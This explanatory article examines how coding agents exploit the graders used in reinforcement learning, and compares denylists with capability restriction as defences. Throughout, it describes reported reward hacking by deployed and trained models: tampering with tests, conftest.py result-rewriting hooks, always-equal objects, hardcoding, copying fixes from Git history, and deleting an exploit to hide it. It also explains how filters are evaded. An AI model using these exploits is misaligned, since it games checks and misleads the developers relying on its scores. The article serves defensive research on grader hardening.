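# Denylists versus capability restriction for keeping coding agents from exploiting their graders

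## What is a grader, and why can a coding agent reach it?

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands and edit code over many turns until it declares the job done. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and is updated to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For most coding tasks, a program called the grader (many papers call it a verifier) assigns the score, which serves as the reward. The grader is usually a test suite and the script that runs it.

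A grader works as long as the agent can satisfy it only by doing the task. But an agent that deletes a failing test can sometimes get the same reward as one that fixes the bug. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task it was meant to measure, and an exploit is a particular way of doing that. Developers can forbid the exploits they know about, or limit the agent's access so that it lacks the means to carry out exploits.

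### One training episode

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical training system. Each task consists of a written problem, a repository (a project's files, often with the history of their changes) and a grader. For every attempt, the system starts a fresh sandbox that it can throw away afterwards. The sandbox is usually a container, a bundle of files and libraries in which programs run apart from the rest of the machine. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most training pipelines for software agents isolate tasks in containers, though the system it presents uses the operating system's kernel directly instead.

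In the agent phase that follows, the agent reads the problem, explores the repository, and repeatedly changes files and runs the program. In one of Du and colleagues' training runs, an attempt took about 47 turns early on and 83 by the end. An average attempt lasted about 15 minutes, including 14 minutes of the agent's own work.

When the agent stops, the grading phase begins, and the grader runs the tests on what the agent left behind. A test suite is a collection of small programs, each of which calls some part of the code and checks the result. Python projects often use pytest, a tool that finds the tests, runs them and reports the outcome. Some tests may be hidden from the agent while it works, so that it cannot write code that fits only those cases. When pytest finishes, it returns an exit code, a small number that any program uses to signal how its run went. pytest's *Exit codes* lists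 seven, including 0 if all the tests were collected and passed, 1 if some failed, and 5 if no tests were found.

Harbor is a framework for running agents in containers, built by the team behind the benchmark Terminal-Bench. The sample grading script in Harbor's *Task Structure* is only a few lines long. It runs pytest, writes a 1 to a text file if the exit code is 0, and otherwise writes a 0. Harbor then reads that number as the reward. The same tasks can be used for training. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a set-up in which the grader runs once after each attempt and the trainer reads the number.

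The agent's code determines the test outcomes, which determine an exit code, which determines the single character in a file that records the reward. A process that can alter the test outcomes, the exit code or the file can set the reward without fixing the bug.

The trainer still has to turn that 0 or 1 into a change in the model. Du and colleagues have the agent attempt each task eight times and score every attempt against the others:

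advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + 0.000001)

If two of the eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25, each pass gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the text the model produced in the passing attempts, including its commands, more likely and the text from the failing attempts less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The formula doesn't account for how an attempt passed. Du and colleagues describe the learning signal as "only as trustworthy as the sandbox and the verifier".

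### Why the grader is within reach

A grader for a coding task has to run code the agent wrote, whereas a grader for multiple-choice questions just compares two strings. In an ordinary Python test, the test file imports the agent's module, so both run in one process with the same memory and permissions. If the grading script runs that process under its own user account, the agent's code can do anything the script can, including writing the reward file. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long software projects, treats submitted code as potentially adversarial for this reason. Its graders run the code as an unprivileged user that cannot write the reward file or read the expected outputs.

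A second problem is that many set-ups run the tests in the same container the agent worked in. This is the default in Harbor, and according to its documentation, the grader then has access to the agent's working directory, installed tools and environment variables. By then the agent has had a quarter of an hour to change the container. It may have swapped a library, left a process running in the background, or altered a settings file that pytest loads on starting, and it may have had good reasons related to the task for doing so.

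A grader can run outside the agent's sandbox, but this is fairly new as a standard feature. In May 2026 Harbor (2026) began letting task authors opt in to a second sandbox for the grader, which it presented as "an additional security boundary". The second sandbox receives only the files that the task's author has declared, so the grader cannot inspect running processes or anything else the agent did not write to a declared file.

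SWE-bench, perhaps the most cited coding benchmark, also has this shared design. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that its evaluator applies the agent's patch inside a container, runs the tests in that same container, and accepts the output. They use the term "isolation failure" for the general flaw of an agent and grader sharing an environment, or even a process. A trust boundary is the line between what the agent can influence and what the grader relies on. Ideally the tests, the tool that runs them and the reward file are all on the grader's side, but in a shared container they can all end up on the agent's.

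In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models try to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for agents working in a terminal, without showing them the graders' source code. The models found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22%. Because the models were told to cheat, this figure measures how many graders an agent could beat, not how often agents try. Du and colleagues recorded edits to test files during training, at rates between 2.4% and 19.4% before they added defences.

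### Forbidding the exploit or removing the means

Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix a bug in how a program parses dates. The project keeps its tests in a folder called tests/, and the developer worries that the agent will edit the tests until they pass.

One remedy is a rule against editing tests/. The developer might put the rule in the prompt, enforce it with a filter that rejects any command touching the folder, or check afterwards and undo the edits. All of these are denylists. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a blocklist, another name for a denylist, as a documented list of elements that a policy blocks. Everything not on the list is allowed. The opposite is an allowlist, which NIST defines as a list of what a policy permits, with everything else blocked.

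The other remedy is to keep the graded tests out of the agent's sandbox. When the agent finishes, the system copies only the date-parsing module into a second sandbox that holds the tests, and runs them there. The agent may edit or delete anything in its own tests/ folder, since those changes don't reach the grader. This approach is called capability restriction, which means giving the agent and its code only the access that the task needs. The output specification is the allowlist of files that may pass from the first sandbox to the second.

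Both remedies stop the exploits the developer anticipated, so the choice between them depends on how they handle the rest. An agent could leave tests/ alone and add a settings file at the top of the project that changes how pytest reports results. A rule against editing tests/ doesn't cover that file, so it takes effect. The second design carries over only listed files for grading, so it leaves this one behind. Wang and colleagues showed that SWE-bench has this gap. Its evaluator restores the test files that the original fix touched but leaves in place any other file the agent created.

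The second design is not fully secure either, because the date-parsing module has to enter the environment that holds the tests and run there.

Real systems often combine the two. Du and colleagues withhold the tests until grading, which is capability restriction, and revert edits to test paths, which is a denylist. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, the scoring rubric enters the container only after the agent's turn ends, and the agent can connect only to the service that runs the model. The benchmark also keeps a list of "tamper flags", such as a modified grader program or a reward file that exists before grading starts. The graders in *Signed RL Environments* (2026) run the agent's code under an account with almost no rights, in a directory that holds only the code and the Python interpreter, and only the administrator account can read the hidden test cases. A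 tamper marker in the record of the attempt still sets the reward to 0.

It therefore makes more sense to classify individual controls than whole systems, according to whether each control allows or refuses an action that nobody foresaw. This distinction is old in network security, and Marcus Ranum's 2005 essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* calls the two policies "default permit" and "default deny". His example of default permit is the early firewall, on which administrators switched off a few services they knew to be dangerous and let everything else in. They then had to race attackers each time a new hole was discovered.

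Ranum could list the thirty or so programs he used and refuse the rest, but nobody can list in advance every command a coding agent might reasonably need to fix a bug. Default deny is practical only for things that have a short list, such as the files that cross to the grader, the internet hosts the agent may contact, or the accounts that may write the reward. Even then, a control can't make finer distinctions than its list does. Harbor's network setting has an allowlist mode that blocks every host not on the list, and the example in its documentation allows pypi.org, the public store of Python packages. If the task is to fix a bug in a published package, that host may have a later release that contains the fix.

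### The threat model

Security engineers usually start from a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is and what they can do. Here the attacker is the agent in training. It can run any command that its account permits, it writes the code that the grader will execute, and it gets many attempts, with a reward after each. The agent counts as an attacker even if it doesn't want to cheat or doesn't know that it is cheating.

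NIST takes the same view in a background page on cheating in AI evaluations, published in late 2025. It holds that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, and that whether the model understood that intent is a separate issue. Zeng and colleagues also leave out motive, defining a grader as hackable if an agent can reach the target reward without satisfying the instruction.

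The agent's motive can be ignored here because training strengthens whatever earns reward. In the earlier example of eight attempts, the task might be too hard for the model. Seven attempts fail honestly, and in the eighth the stuck agent changes a test so that it passes. The group mean is now 0.125, and the eighth attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6. If four of the eight attempts had fixed the bug properly, each of those four would have got +1.0. The update therefore pushes the model hard towards editing tests, when without the exploit it would have learned nothing from the group. Tasks this hard are common unless developers filter them out. Du and colleagues screened candidate tasks with four attempts each, and the screening model failed all four on 72.7% of the tasks in the unscreened pool. Because a fluke in one attempt can become a habit, it is sensible to design the sandbox as if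 against a determined attacker, even if no attempt has begun with the aim of cheating.

More skilful models may make this worse. NIST's page cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks, which could be passed only by cheating, and found that more capable models generally cheated more. "Capable" here refers to a model's skill, but security engineers use "capability" to mean a right of access that a program holds. Wang and colleagues use the word in roughly that way when they list "excessive permissions" as a flaw and give administrator rights inside the sandbox and unrestricted internet access as examples of unnecessary capabilities. Capability restriction, in this security sense, changes only which files, accounts and network hosts the agent and its code can reach. The model keeps its skill, including any knowledge of how to tamper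 with pytest.

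## Which exploits have coding agents used against their graders?

A coding agent can exploit its grader at any point between its first edit and when the score is written to the reward file. In some exploits, the agent changes the tests or takes over the process that runs them. In others, it leaves the grader unchanged and submits passing code without working out the fix.

What we can learn from each report depends on who carried out the exploit. When an agent cheats successfully in training, the update makes it more likely to cheat again. Deployed models, which evaluators and customers run after training, don't learn from their scores, so their exploits are probably habits from training. Auditors build exploits on purpose to test a grader, and a successful one proves that the grader can be exploited but not that agents find the exploit unprompted.

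### Changing the tests

An agent that can't fix a broken date parser can edit the test so that the wrong date passes. It can also mark the test to be skipped, because pytest doesn't count a skipped test as a failure. Deleting the test works too, as long as other tests remain, because pytest exits with a nonzero code when it finds no tests.

The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, calls this "test-oracle tampering" in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents. The label also covers changes to prepared test data and stored reference outputs. The team uses a separate category, "evaluation-harness tampering", for agents that leave the tests alone but change how they are run, such as by altering pytest's settings, the time limits or the selection of tests. Setting pytest to ignore a failing test file has the same effect as deleting the file.

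Many graders guard against edited tests by restoring the originals before scoring. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST, searched its old evaluation logs for cheating, including logs from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. It found five models editing test code to change expected outputs, suppress warnings or skip failing tests. OpenAI's o4-mini did so most often, in eight cases. None of these edits helped, because the scoring system restored the test files.

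### Taking over the test process

Restoring the files doesn't help if the agent's code can interfere with the tests while they run. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom deliberately made training environments vulnerable to three such exploits, following an earlier study by Anthropic.

One exploit ends the process before the test's assertions run. The test calls the agent's function to check the value it returns, but the function exits the whole program with code 0 instead of returning. A grader that checks only the exit code records a pass. A grader that also requires a result for every test by name would detect the missing results.

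Another exploit uses an object that compares as equal to everything. A typical test asserts that the agent's result equals the expected value, and Python makes that comparison by calling the result's `__eq__` method. Because the agent wrote the code that produces the result, it can return an object whose `__eq__` always returns `True`, so the assertion passes whatever the expected value is.

METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's deployed model o3 exploited its grader unprompted on a task that rewarded fast computation. Instead of the expected array of numbers, o3 returned a tiny stand-in that had the right shape and type to pass the preliminary checks and a comparison that always reported a match. Because the stand-in required almost no computation, the code also finished in about zero milliseconds.

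Python also lets running code replace functions in modules that are already loaded, including the function that runs the tests. In another of METR's examples, o3 had to write a program that solves coding-contest problems, and it replaced the evaluator with a function that always reports success. The first version crashed because the scoring script expected an asynchronous function. o3 used its debugging skill, which training is supposed to improve, to diagnose the error and rewrite the fake evaluator to match, after which the measured accuracy was always 1.0.

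### How a new file defeats SWE-bench

The third exploit in Golechha and colleagues' environments adds a file called conftest.py, and it works against SWE-bench as well.

Each SWE-bench task comes from a real bug report in a public project. The project's developers fixed the bug and usually changed some tests at the same time, and SWE-bench uses those tests for grading. The evaluator restores only the files listed in the developers' test patch before it runs the tests, so a new file in the agent's patch is still there during grading.

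pytest gives the name conftest.py a special meaning. Projects use such a file for set-up code that many tests share, and pytest loads it automatically, without any test having to import it. The file can register hooks, which are functions that pytest calls at fixed points in a run. At one of those points pytest records the outcome of a test, and a hook there can change the record.

Suppose the agent gives up on the date bug and submits a patch containing nothing except a conftest.py at the top of the project. Grading then goes as follows:

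1. The evaluator applies the patch and resets the listed test files, which the agent never touched.
2. pytest starts, finds the new conftest.py and registers its hook.
3. The date test runs against the broken parser and fails, as it should.
4. pytest draws up a report with the outcome "failed", and the hook changes it to "passed".
5. The evaluator reads the altered output and marks the bug as fixed.

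Wang and colleagues wrote this exploit by hand in nine lines, and it passes almost every task in the benchmark. It doesn't depend on the project or the bug, so an agent that learned it could reuse it across tasks.

Wang and colleagues class the flaw as trusting untrusted output, because the evaluator accepts what pytest prints even though pytest runs in a container with files the agent wrote. A longer list of files to restore would not have fixed this. Banning the name conftest.py would also hinder honest agents, since many projects have such a file and some fixes need to change it.

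It's less clear how readily agents would find this exploit unaided. Golechha and colleagues' models learned to hack in environments that allowed it, but the researchers had described the exploits beforehand, either in the prompt or in training documents. The closest unprompted case is in CAISI's logs. There o3 added a file called sitecustomize.py, which Python loads when it starts, to make the tests import a newer release of the library instead of the code o3 was supposed to repair. The attempt never succeeded, but o3 had evidently thought of using a file that loads automatically.

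### Replacing a program the grader calls

A grading script mostly calls other programs by name, such as one to download a package and another to run the tests. The operating system runs whatever file it finds under each name. An agent with administrator rights in a container it shares with the grader can put a different file under one of those names while it works, and the grader will run that file later.

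The blogger hrbrmstr (2026) describes an exploit of this kind that researchers at Berkeley built for Terminal-Bench. A wrapper replaces system programs with stubs that make the tests pass, and it scores 100% on all 89 tasks. Like the conftest.py exploit, it requires no understanding of the task. The evidence for this class of exploit comes from auditors rather than from agents acting on their own. Such exploits may well be rarer in practice, since an agent has to think about how the grading script works rather than about the tests in front of it.

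### Special-casing the visible tests

An agent can also pass without interfering with the grader. If the tests check the parser on three dates, the agent can write a function that recognises those dates and returns the expected answers. This is often called hardcoding.

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how often agents exploit their graders when doing so is easy. It uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The agent works on each problem for ten minutes in a folder that holds the problem, an empty solution, the test cases and the script that runs them, and it may edit any of these files. The researchers hold back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent. Language-model judges, the held-back tests and a check for edited files flag suspicious attempts, and a person then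 decides whether each one exploited the grader.

On the 145 problems with clear requirements, cheating was rare. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 hardcoded answers in 0.7% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4 in 2.1%, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro in none. Only Gemini changed the test script before its last test run. It did so once, and its solution was correct. It also deleted test files in five cases, but only after passing, apparently to tidy up. A detector that counts every edit to a test file as cheating would have wrongly flagged these cases.

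On the nine remaining problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. In one, a vast number of pairs were correct for one input, but the test accepted only (20250126, 1). Codex hardcoded answers on four of the nine problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Nine problems is a tiny sample, and it's debatable whether matching an arbitrary answer is even wrong when the test demands it. Still, an agent will meet many faulty tests in training, and each time it passes one by special-casing, training reinforces that behavior.

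Hardcoding is also hard to distinguish from an honest but incomplete attempt. Claude Code gave what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions on 20.7% of the clear problems. One such program searched every possibility for small inputs and printed 0 for large ones, on the guess that most large cases had that answer. Gabor and colleagues don't count these solutions as reward hacking, but three of them passed the hidden tests as well as the visible ones. Hidden tests catch an agent that has memorised the visible cases more reliably than one that has guessed a pattern common to both sets.

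*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) removed some of this ambiguity by planting one wrong test among the right ones, so a program that passes every test must contain code that produces a wrong answer. The model gets three tries with feedback and may enter a command to give up if it can't solve the problem or notices a mistake. Models often wrote such code even though they could give up, and the version with easy problems had one of the highest average exploit rates of the study's eight settings.

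In real repositories, agents can special-case by removing a check. CAISI describes a bug in which a library assertion failed when keys and values overlapped. The fix proposed in the bug report was to remove the duplicates, but o4-mini commented out the assertion instead, and the tests passed.

### Copying an existing solution

Most tasks built from real repositories have a known solution because somebody has already fixed the bug. Solution leakage occurs when the agent finds that fix and copies it. The patch is correct, so neither hidden tests nor a perfectly isolated grader will reject it. The reward then reinforces searching for answers, which won't help on a bug that nobody has fixed.

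The nearest source of the answer is often the repository itself. Git stores the versions of a project, and a carelessly prepared task may include versions from after the bug was fixed. Wang and colleagues report that IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by reading the Git log and copying the fix.

Agents also look for answers online. *The Verification Horizon* describes a training attempt in which the agent worked out which proposed change had fixed its bug and requested the text of that change from GitHub. CAISI had given its agents internet access so that they could install packages, and o3 used it to read the latest version of the function it was meant to repair. In other runs, o3 installed the newest release of the library and read its source code. According to NIST, Scale AI found that blocking Hugging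 Face, which hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' scores by about 15%.

An agent can also take the answer from the grader itself. METR asked o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics chip, and the scoring code calculated the correct result before calling o3's routine in the same process. o3's code searched back through the functions that had called it, found the stored result and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the routine appeared to take almost no time.

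Occasionally the grader supplies the solution without any action by the agent. Du and colleagues found that the grading script wrongly applied the reference fix in about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected, so the reward in those tasks does not measure what the agent did.

### How often the exploits occur

The highest rates come from training, at least for actions that might be exploits. Before adding defences, Du and colleagues recorded agents reading Git history at rates of 4.6% to 20.5% and downloading the reference fix at 1.9%, in addition to the test edits already mentioned (2.4% to 19.4%).

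The Qwen Team had an automated reviewer label attempts by one of its models, Qwen-Turbo, on training tasks. The table gives the share of attempts that showed each behaviour and the share of those attempts that passed. Of all attempts, 59.99% passed.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Writing code specialised to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the repository's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
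| Choosing a patch by guessing how the grader works | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Altering the test settings or environment | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Searching outside sources for information about the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieving the fix itself | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Altering the tests or expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% |

The team had already partly secured the environment behind these figures by removing later commits (saved changes) from the repositories and cutting off the network for tasks that didn't need it. Agents still searched the history in about a fifth of attempts, and those attempts passed slightly less often than average. Attempts that retrieved the fix itself had a pass rate 12 percentage points above average.

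*The Verification Horizon* interprets the low pass rates for tampering as a sign that securing the environment had made known exploits less useful. This may be right, but the table is not enough to show it. Agents probably tamper more when they are stuck, and stuck agents would have passed less than 59.99% of the time anyway. A 41% pass rate could still be higher than those attempts would have reached without tampering. All seven behaviours correlate only weakly with passing.

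Both sets of training figures are best read as rates of actions that could lead to an exploit, not of proven cheating. Developers read Git history for legitimate reasons, and a good bug fix often comes with new or updated tests. The rates are still worrying in training, because an agent that often edits tests will eventually find an edit that raises its reward.

Estimates of how often deployed models reward hack vary widely with the setting. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks, but it was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which consists of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and perhaps also prompted the model to try. Another possible explanation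 is that the RE-Bench tasks are harder.

Hamin and Edelman report much lower figures in their overview of CAISI's findings. On SWE-bench Verified, models succeeded by looking up newer code in 0.1% of logs and by disabling checks or adding test-specific logic in 0.2%. These figures are lower bounds averaged over five models, most of which had no detected successes of either kind. The share of logs in which a model succeeded by cheating reached 4.8% on CVE-Bench, where agents are supposed to attack a server through a particular known vulnerability. Some models instead flooded the server until it crashed, which the grader accepted.

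CAISI also saw many more attempts than successes, so its low figures partly reflect graders that restored their tests. Those figures describe models from 2025 and earlier, and a more recent case suggests that some exploits may be harder to spot. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Anthropic in which its model Claude Mythos Preview deleted an exploit after running it, so anyone inspecting only the files left at the end would have missed it.

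There is fairly good evidence that deployed models pick up these habits in training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. All four exploited their tasks more often afterwards, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere, as one would expect if the models had trained mainly on coding tasks with imperfect graders. But the comparison doesn't show whether the models cheated during that training. They may have generalised from honest attempts to score well.

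The most extreme results come from audits. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the team behind the Terminal-Bench exploit scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks without solving a task. Wang and colleagues, also at Berkeley, later had an automated auditor attack ten benchmarks, and it reached near-perfect scores on nine. The auditor could use only information and actions available to a model during an ordinary evaluation, so an agent in training could in principle do the same. Most of the 219 flaws it found affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. A training system can probably tolerate a few flaws that each affect a single task, but one that affects the whole benchmark could give an agent full reward on every task.

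### What each exploit needs

An agent that edits tests, replaces programs or runs code that changes the result channel is using access that the task doesn't require, so removing that access stops the exploit. The result channel consists of the reports, exit codes and files that carry the outcome to the reward.

Hardcoding and solution leakage depend on what an agent knows as much as on what it is allowed to do. An agent that hardcodes the answers for three dates needs only permission to write the date parser, which it must have, and knowledge of which dates the tests will check. An agent that copies a fix from Git history needs only to read a repository that contains the fix. Stopping these exploits requires controlling what the agent can find out, as well as what it can change.

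The table lists the access each exploit relied on and the kind of evidence for it. "Staged training" means training in environments that researchers made vulnerable on purpose.

| Exploit | Authority or information it uses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Editing or deleting tests | Write access to the tests | Training, deployed models |
| Exiting with code 0 before the assertions | Control of the test process | Staged training |
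| Returning an object that equals everything | Control of the test process | Staged training, deployed models |
| Adding a conftest.py | Write access to files pytest loads, and through them to the result channel | Staged training, auditors |
| Redefining the function that runs the tests | Control of the test process and write access to the result channel | Deployed models |
| Replacing a program the grader calls | Write access to the grader's tools, and through them to the result channel | Auditors |
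| Special-casing the visible tests | Knowledge of the test cases; no authority beyond writing the solution | Training, deployed models |
| Copying the fix from Git history | Read access to history that contains the fix | Training, deployed models |
| Downloading the fix | Network access to a site that has the fix | Training, deployed models |
| Reading the answer from the grader's memory | Control of the test process while it holds the answer | Deployed models |

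## How do denylists work, and why do blocked exploits come back in other forms?

Developers check a denylist against the commands an agent issues, the code it submits, the files it has changed or the sites it contacts. Alternatively, they put the list in the prompt and rely on the agent to comply. Most training systems combine several of these methods, often because developers added a new one each time they saw a new exploit.

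### Where the checks go

Many systems match the text of a coding agent's commands against a denylist. The agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command or edit a file, and the software that carries out a call can inspect it first. *AuraForge* (2026), a project that trains coding agents to write secure code, blocks internet and package-manager access this way. The network connection itself can stay up, because the check only matches commands that would use it.

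Other checks scan the submitted code. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents in 147 environments, some of which require a whole system written from scratch in one language. One team was supposed to write a database server in Rust, but its program launched a server written in Python. The build now rejects any Rust program that imports the standard functions for starting another process, including fork, system and popen.

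Developers also protect files by restoring the originals before grading, as *Maco-RL* (2026) does with test files, or by comparing hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents that changes when the contents do. It protects only the content used to compute it. Zarov and colleagues found a proof checker that hashed the types of the definitions in a file but not their bodies, so an agent could rewrite the bodies freely. They also rejected hashing the checking tools from inside the sandbox, because an agent with administrator rights can replace the program that computes the hash.

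A proxy (a server that all outgoing traffic passes through) can enforce a network denylist by refusing requests to listed sites. The proxy Zarov and colleagues built can also tell apart paths on the same site, so a rule can block one project's pages and leave the rest of GitHub open.

The prompt is the cheapest place for a list, and the only one where nothing enforces it.

Deleting leaked fixes from the sandbox before training is harder to classify. It restricts capability, because the agent can no longer copy those fixes, but the developer usually works from a list of known leaks, which can be incomplete like any other list. *Maco-RL* reports that models copied fixes from Git history, a leftover build folder and a second copy of the source code. The team then deleted all of these, along with installed copies of the target projects, but this would have missed an answer stored anywhere else.

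### The Qwen3-Coder-Next case

The best-known denylist in agent training comes from the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open-weight coding model, partly through reinforcement learning on bugs from real repositories. Before training, the team tried to hide any later commits that contained the fix. It removed the branches and tags, which are names that point to commits, and the remotes, which are links to copies of the project on servers such as GitHub.

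This worked for a while. Later in training, agents began reconnecting the local repository to GitHub with `git remote add`, or fetching the history with `git clone` or curl, a program that downloads files from the web. As the model became more skilful, it found more commands that retrieved the answer. The team wrote that it knew of no earlier reports of this behaviour.

Cutting off the network would have closed all of these routes, but the team considered that unreasonable because agents need a connection to set up their environment, read documentation and install packages. Instead, it wrote a rule that blocks any tool call containing both a link to a repository, such as github.com followed by a project's name, and a keyword for network access, such as git, curl or wget. The agent receives a message identifying the prohibited action and continues working.

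The rule is fairly precise because it requires both parts. An agent can still run `git diff` on its own changes or use curl to read a documentation page. The team reports that manual inspection confirmed that reward hacking was "effectively eliminated". With the blocker in place, the average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130 during training, which the team took as a sign that the model had learned to work on longer problems.

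This is evidence that a simple rule can suppress the exploits it targets. It is weaker evidence that no other exploits remained, because the report doesn't say how many attempts people read, and people recognise a familiar exploit more easily than a new one. The rule also has gaps, judging from its description. For example, an agent could save the link to a file in one call and download from it in the next, so that neither call contains both parts.

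Xiaomi's report on its *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) models shows another gap, which appeared during training. An agent that had to fix a bug in pytest installed a later release with `pip install pytest==5.4.3`, a command that contains no repository link, and read the fix in the installed source code. Another agent looked up a ticket's history in Django's bug tracker to find the change that had fixed its bug. Xiaomi also saw agents download single files from GitHub and clone whole projects, which the Qwen rule would probably have caught.

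*The Verification Horizon*, a later paper from the Qwen Team, calls clean-up and network restrictions "insufficient on their own" because agents, as they improve, may discover shortcuts that are hard to anticipate. The team added a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor that reviews the whole attempt. On three variants of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that the model passed by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it passed cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The model and set-up differ from those of Qwen3-Coder-Next, so the 28.57% doesn't contradict the earlier report, but the later paper suggests that the team no longer regarded the problem as solved.

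IQuest Research describes a similar process for its open model *IQuest-Q1* (2026). Its developers write blocking rules based on the hacks they observe. They install the rules in the agent programs Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode as hooks, which are small programs that run before each tool call. A blocked call returns an explanation so that the agent can continue another way. After the attempts finish, scripts and a language-model judge search the commands, outputs and submitted code for hacks that got past the rules. The developers remove confirmed hacks from the training data and use them to write more rules.

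IQuest publishes no hacking rates, so we can't tell how well this works. But the procedure has a built-in delay, because a new exploit has to succeed at least once, and someone has to notice it, before anyone can write a rule against it.

### One effect, many expressions

Denylists usually describe how exploit code looks, but the grader is vulnerable to the exploit's effect, which an agent can often produce in many ways.

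Suppose a developer wants to stop submitted code from ending the test process early with exit code 0. The obvious rule, banning `sys.exit(0)`, blocks a call that wouldn't have worked inside a pytest test, because it raises a `SystemExit` exception that pytest catches and counts as a failed test. `os._exit(0)` does work, because it ends the process immediately without raising an exception. If the developer bans that too, the code can call the C library's exit function or use `os.execv` to replace the test process with a program that finishes successfully. It can also build the banned name from two harmless strings at runtime, so that the name never appears in the file the filter reads.

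Git offers just as many options. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists the commands that coding models used to look for later versions of a project. `git log`, `git show` and `git diff` can read another branch by name. Other commands search Git's stored data. `git cat-file` can list every object, `git fsck` can find commits that no branch points to, and `git reflog` can recover earlier positions of a branch. An agent can also read the files in the .git folder directly, without running Git.

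These commands are hard to ban because they all have ordinary uses. Running `git show` with a commit's identifier is normal debugging if the commit is older than the bug report, but it is copying the answer if the commit is newer and contains the fix. The command may look the same in both cases. A filter would have to look up the commit's date to tell them apart, and it's simpler to delete the later commits.

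The same goes for files that change how tests run. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes a guide for spotting reward hacks that groups sitecustomize.py, usercustomize.py, files ending in .pth, conftest.py, pytest.ini, tox.ini, setup.cfg and an environment variable that passes extra options to pytest under a single heading. A developer who protected only conftest.py would miss the rest. But Kim and colleagues also warn against treating every change to these files as tampering. In tasks from the Sphinx project, around 200 of 220 submitted patches contained identical configuration-file changes that came from the container, not the agent.

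Zarov and colleagues repeatedly ran into this problem in their from-scratch tasks, where the underlying trick was to have an existing program do the work. After the Rust server that launched Python, they found a Go program that contained a renamed copy of a standard library, and a Python version of Git that passed its hardest operation to an existing tool. A C compiler got around the restrictions by producing programs that called the real compiler, gcc, when the grader ran them. A ban on starting processes would block some of these exploits, but not the copied library.

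In Zarov and colleagues' most striking example, agents had to write a C compiler and could see the test programs. To catch compilers that looked up the expected outputs, the grader also used copies of the programs with renamed variables and different spacing. One agent built a lookup table that ignored variable names and spacing. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest compiler. When the researchers added other alterations, such as redundant parentheses and numbers written in a different form, the table failed on 98.6% of the programs. They consider newly generated test programs the only complete fix.

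### What Rice's theorem rules out

A more ambitious filter would ignore how the code is written and work out what it does. Rice's theorem (1953), which *The Verification Horizon* mentions in a footnote, limits this approach. It states that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

No filter can correctly determine, for every submission, whether it will end the test process early with code 0. For any program P, someone could write a submission that simulates P and then calls `os._exit(0)` if P finishes. That submission exits early exactly when P finishes, so a perfect filter could be used to determine whether any program finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it.

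The theorem rules out a filter that makes no mistakes in either direction, but not one that rejects everything it can't verify. Zarov and colleagues' Rust build forbids all code marked "unsafe", because such code could start a process without using any of the banned functions. For OCaml, they read the build files with a program that rejects anything it doesn't recognise. These are effectively allowlists, so they also reject some honest code. Real graders also have time limits, so in principle one could run the submission and see what happens, but by then the code that the filter was supposed to stop would already have run.

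In practice, the undecidable cases matter less than how much an ordinary programming language lets code do. Python is a good example because its developers spent years trying to run untrusted Python code safely inside Python itself.

The first attempt was rexec, short for "restricted execution", a module in early versions of Python's standard library. It ran code with a reduced set of modules and replaced dangerous built-in functions, such as the one that opens files, with guarded versions. Later changes to the language gave programs new ways to reach what rexec had hidden. The developers disabled the module in Python 2.3, in 2003, because it had known security holes that they couldn't readily fix, and they removed it in Python 3.

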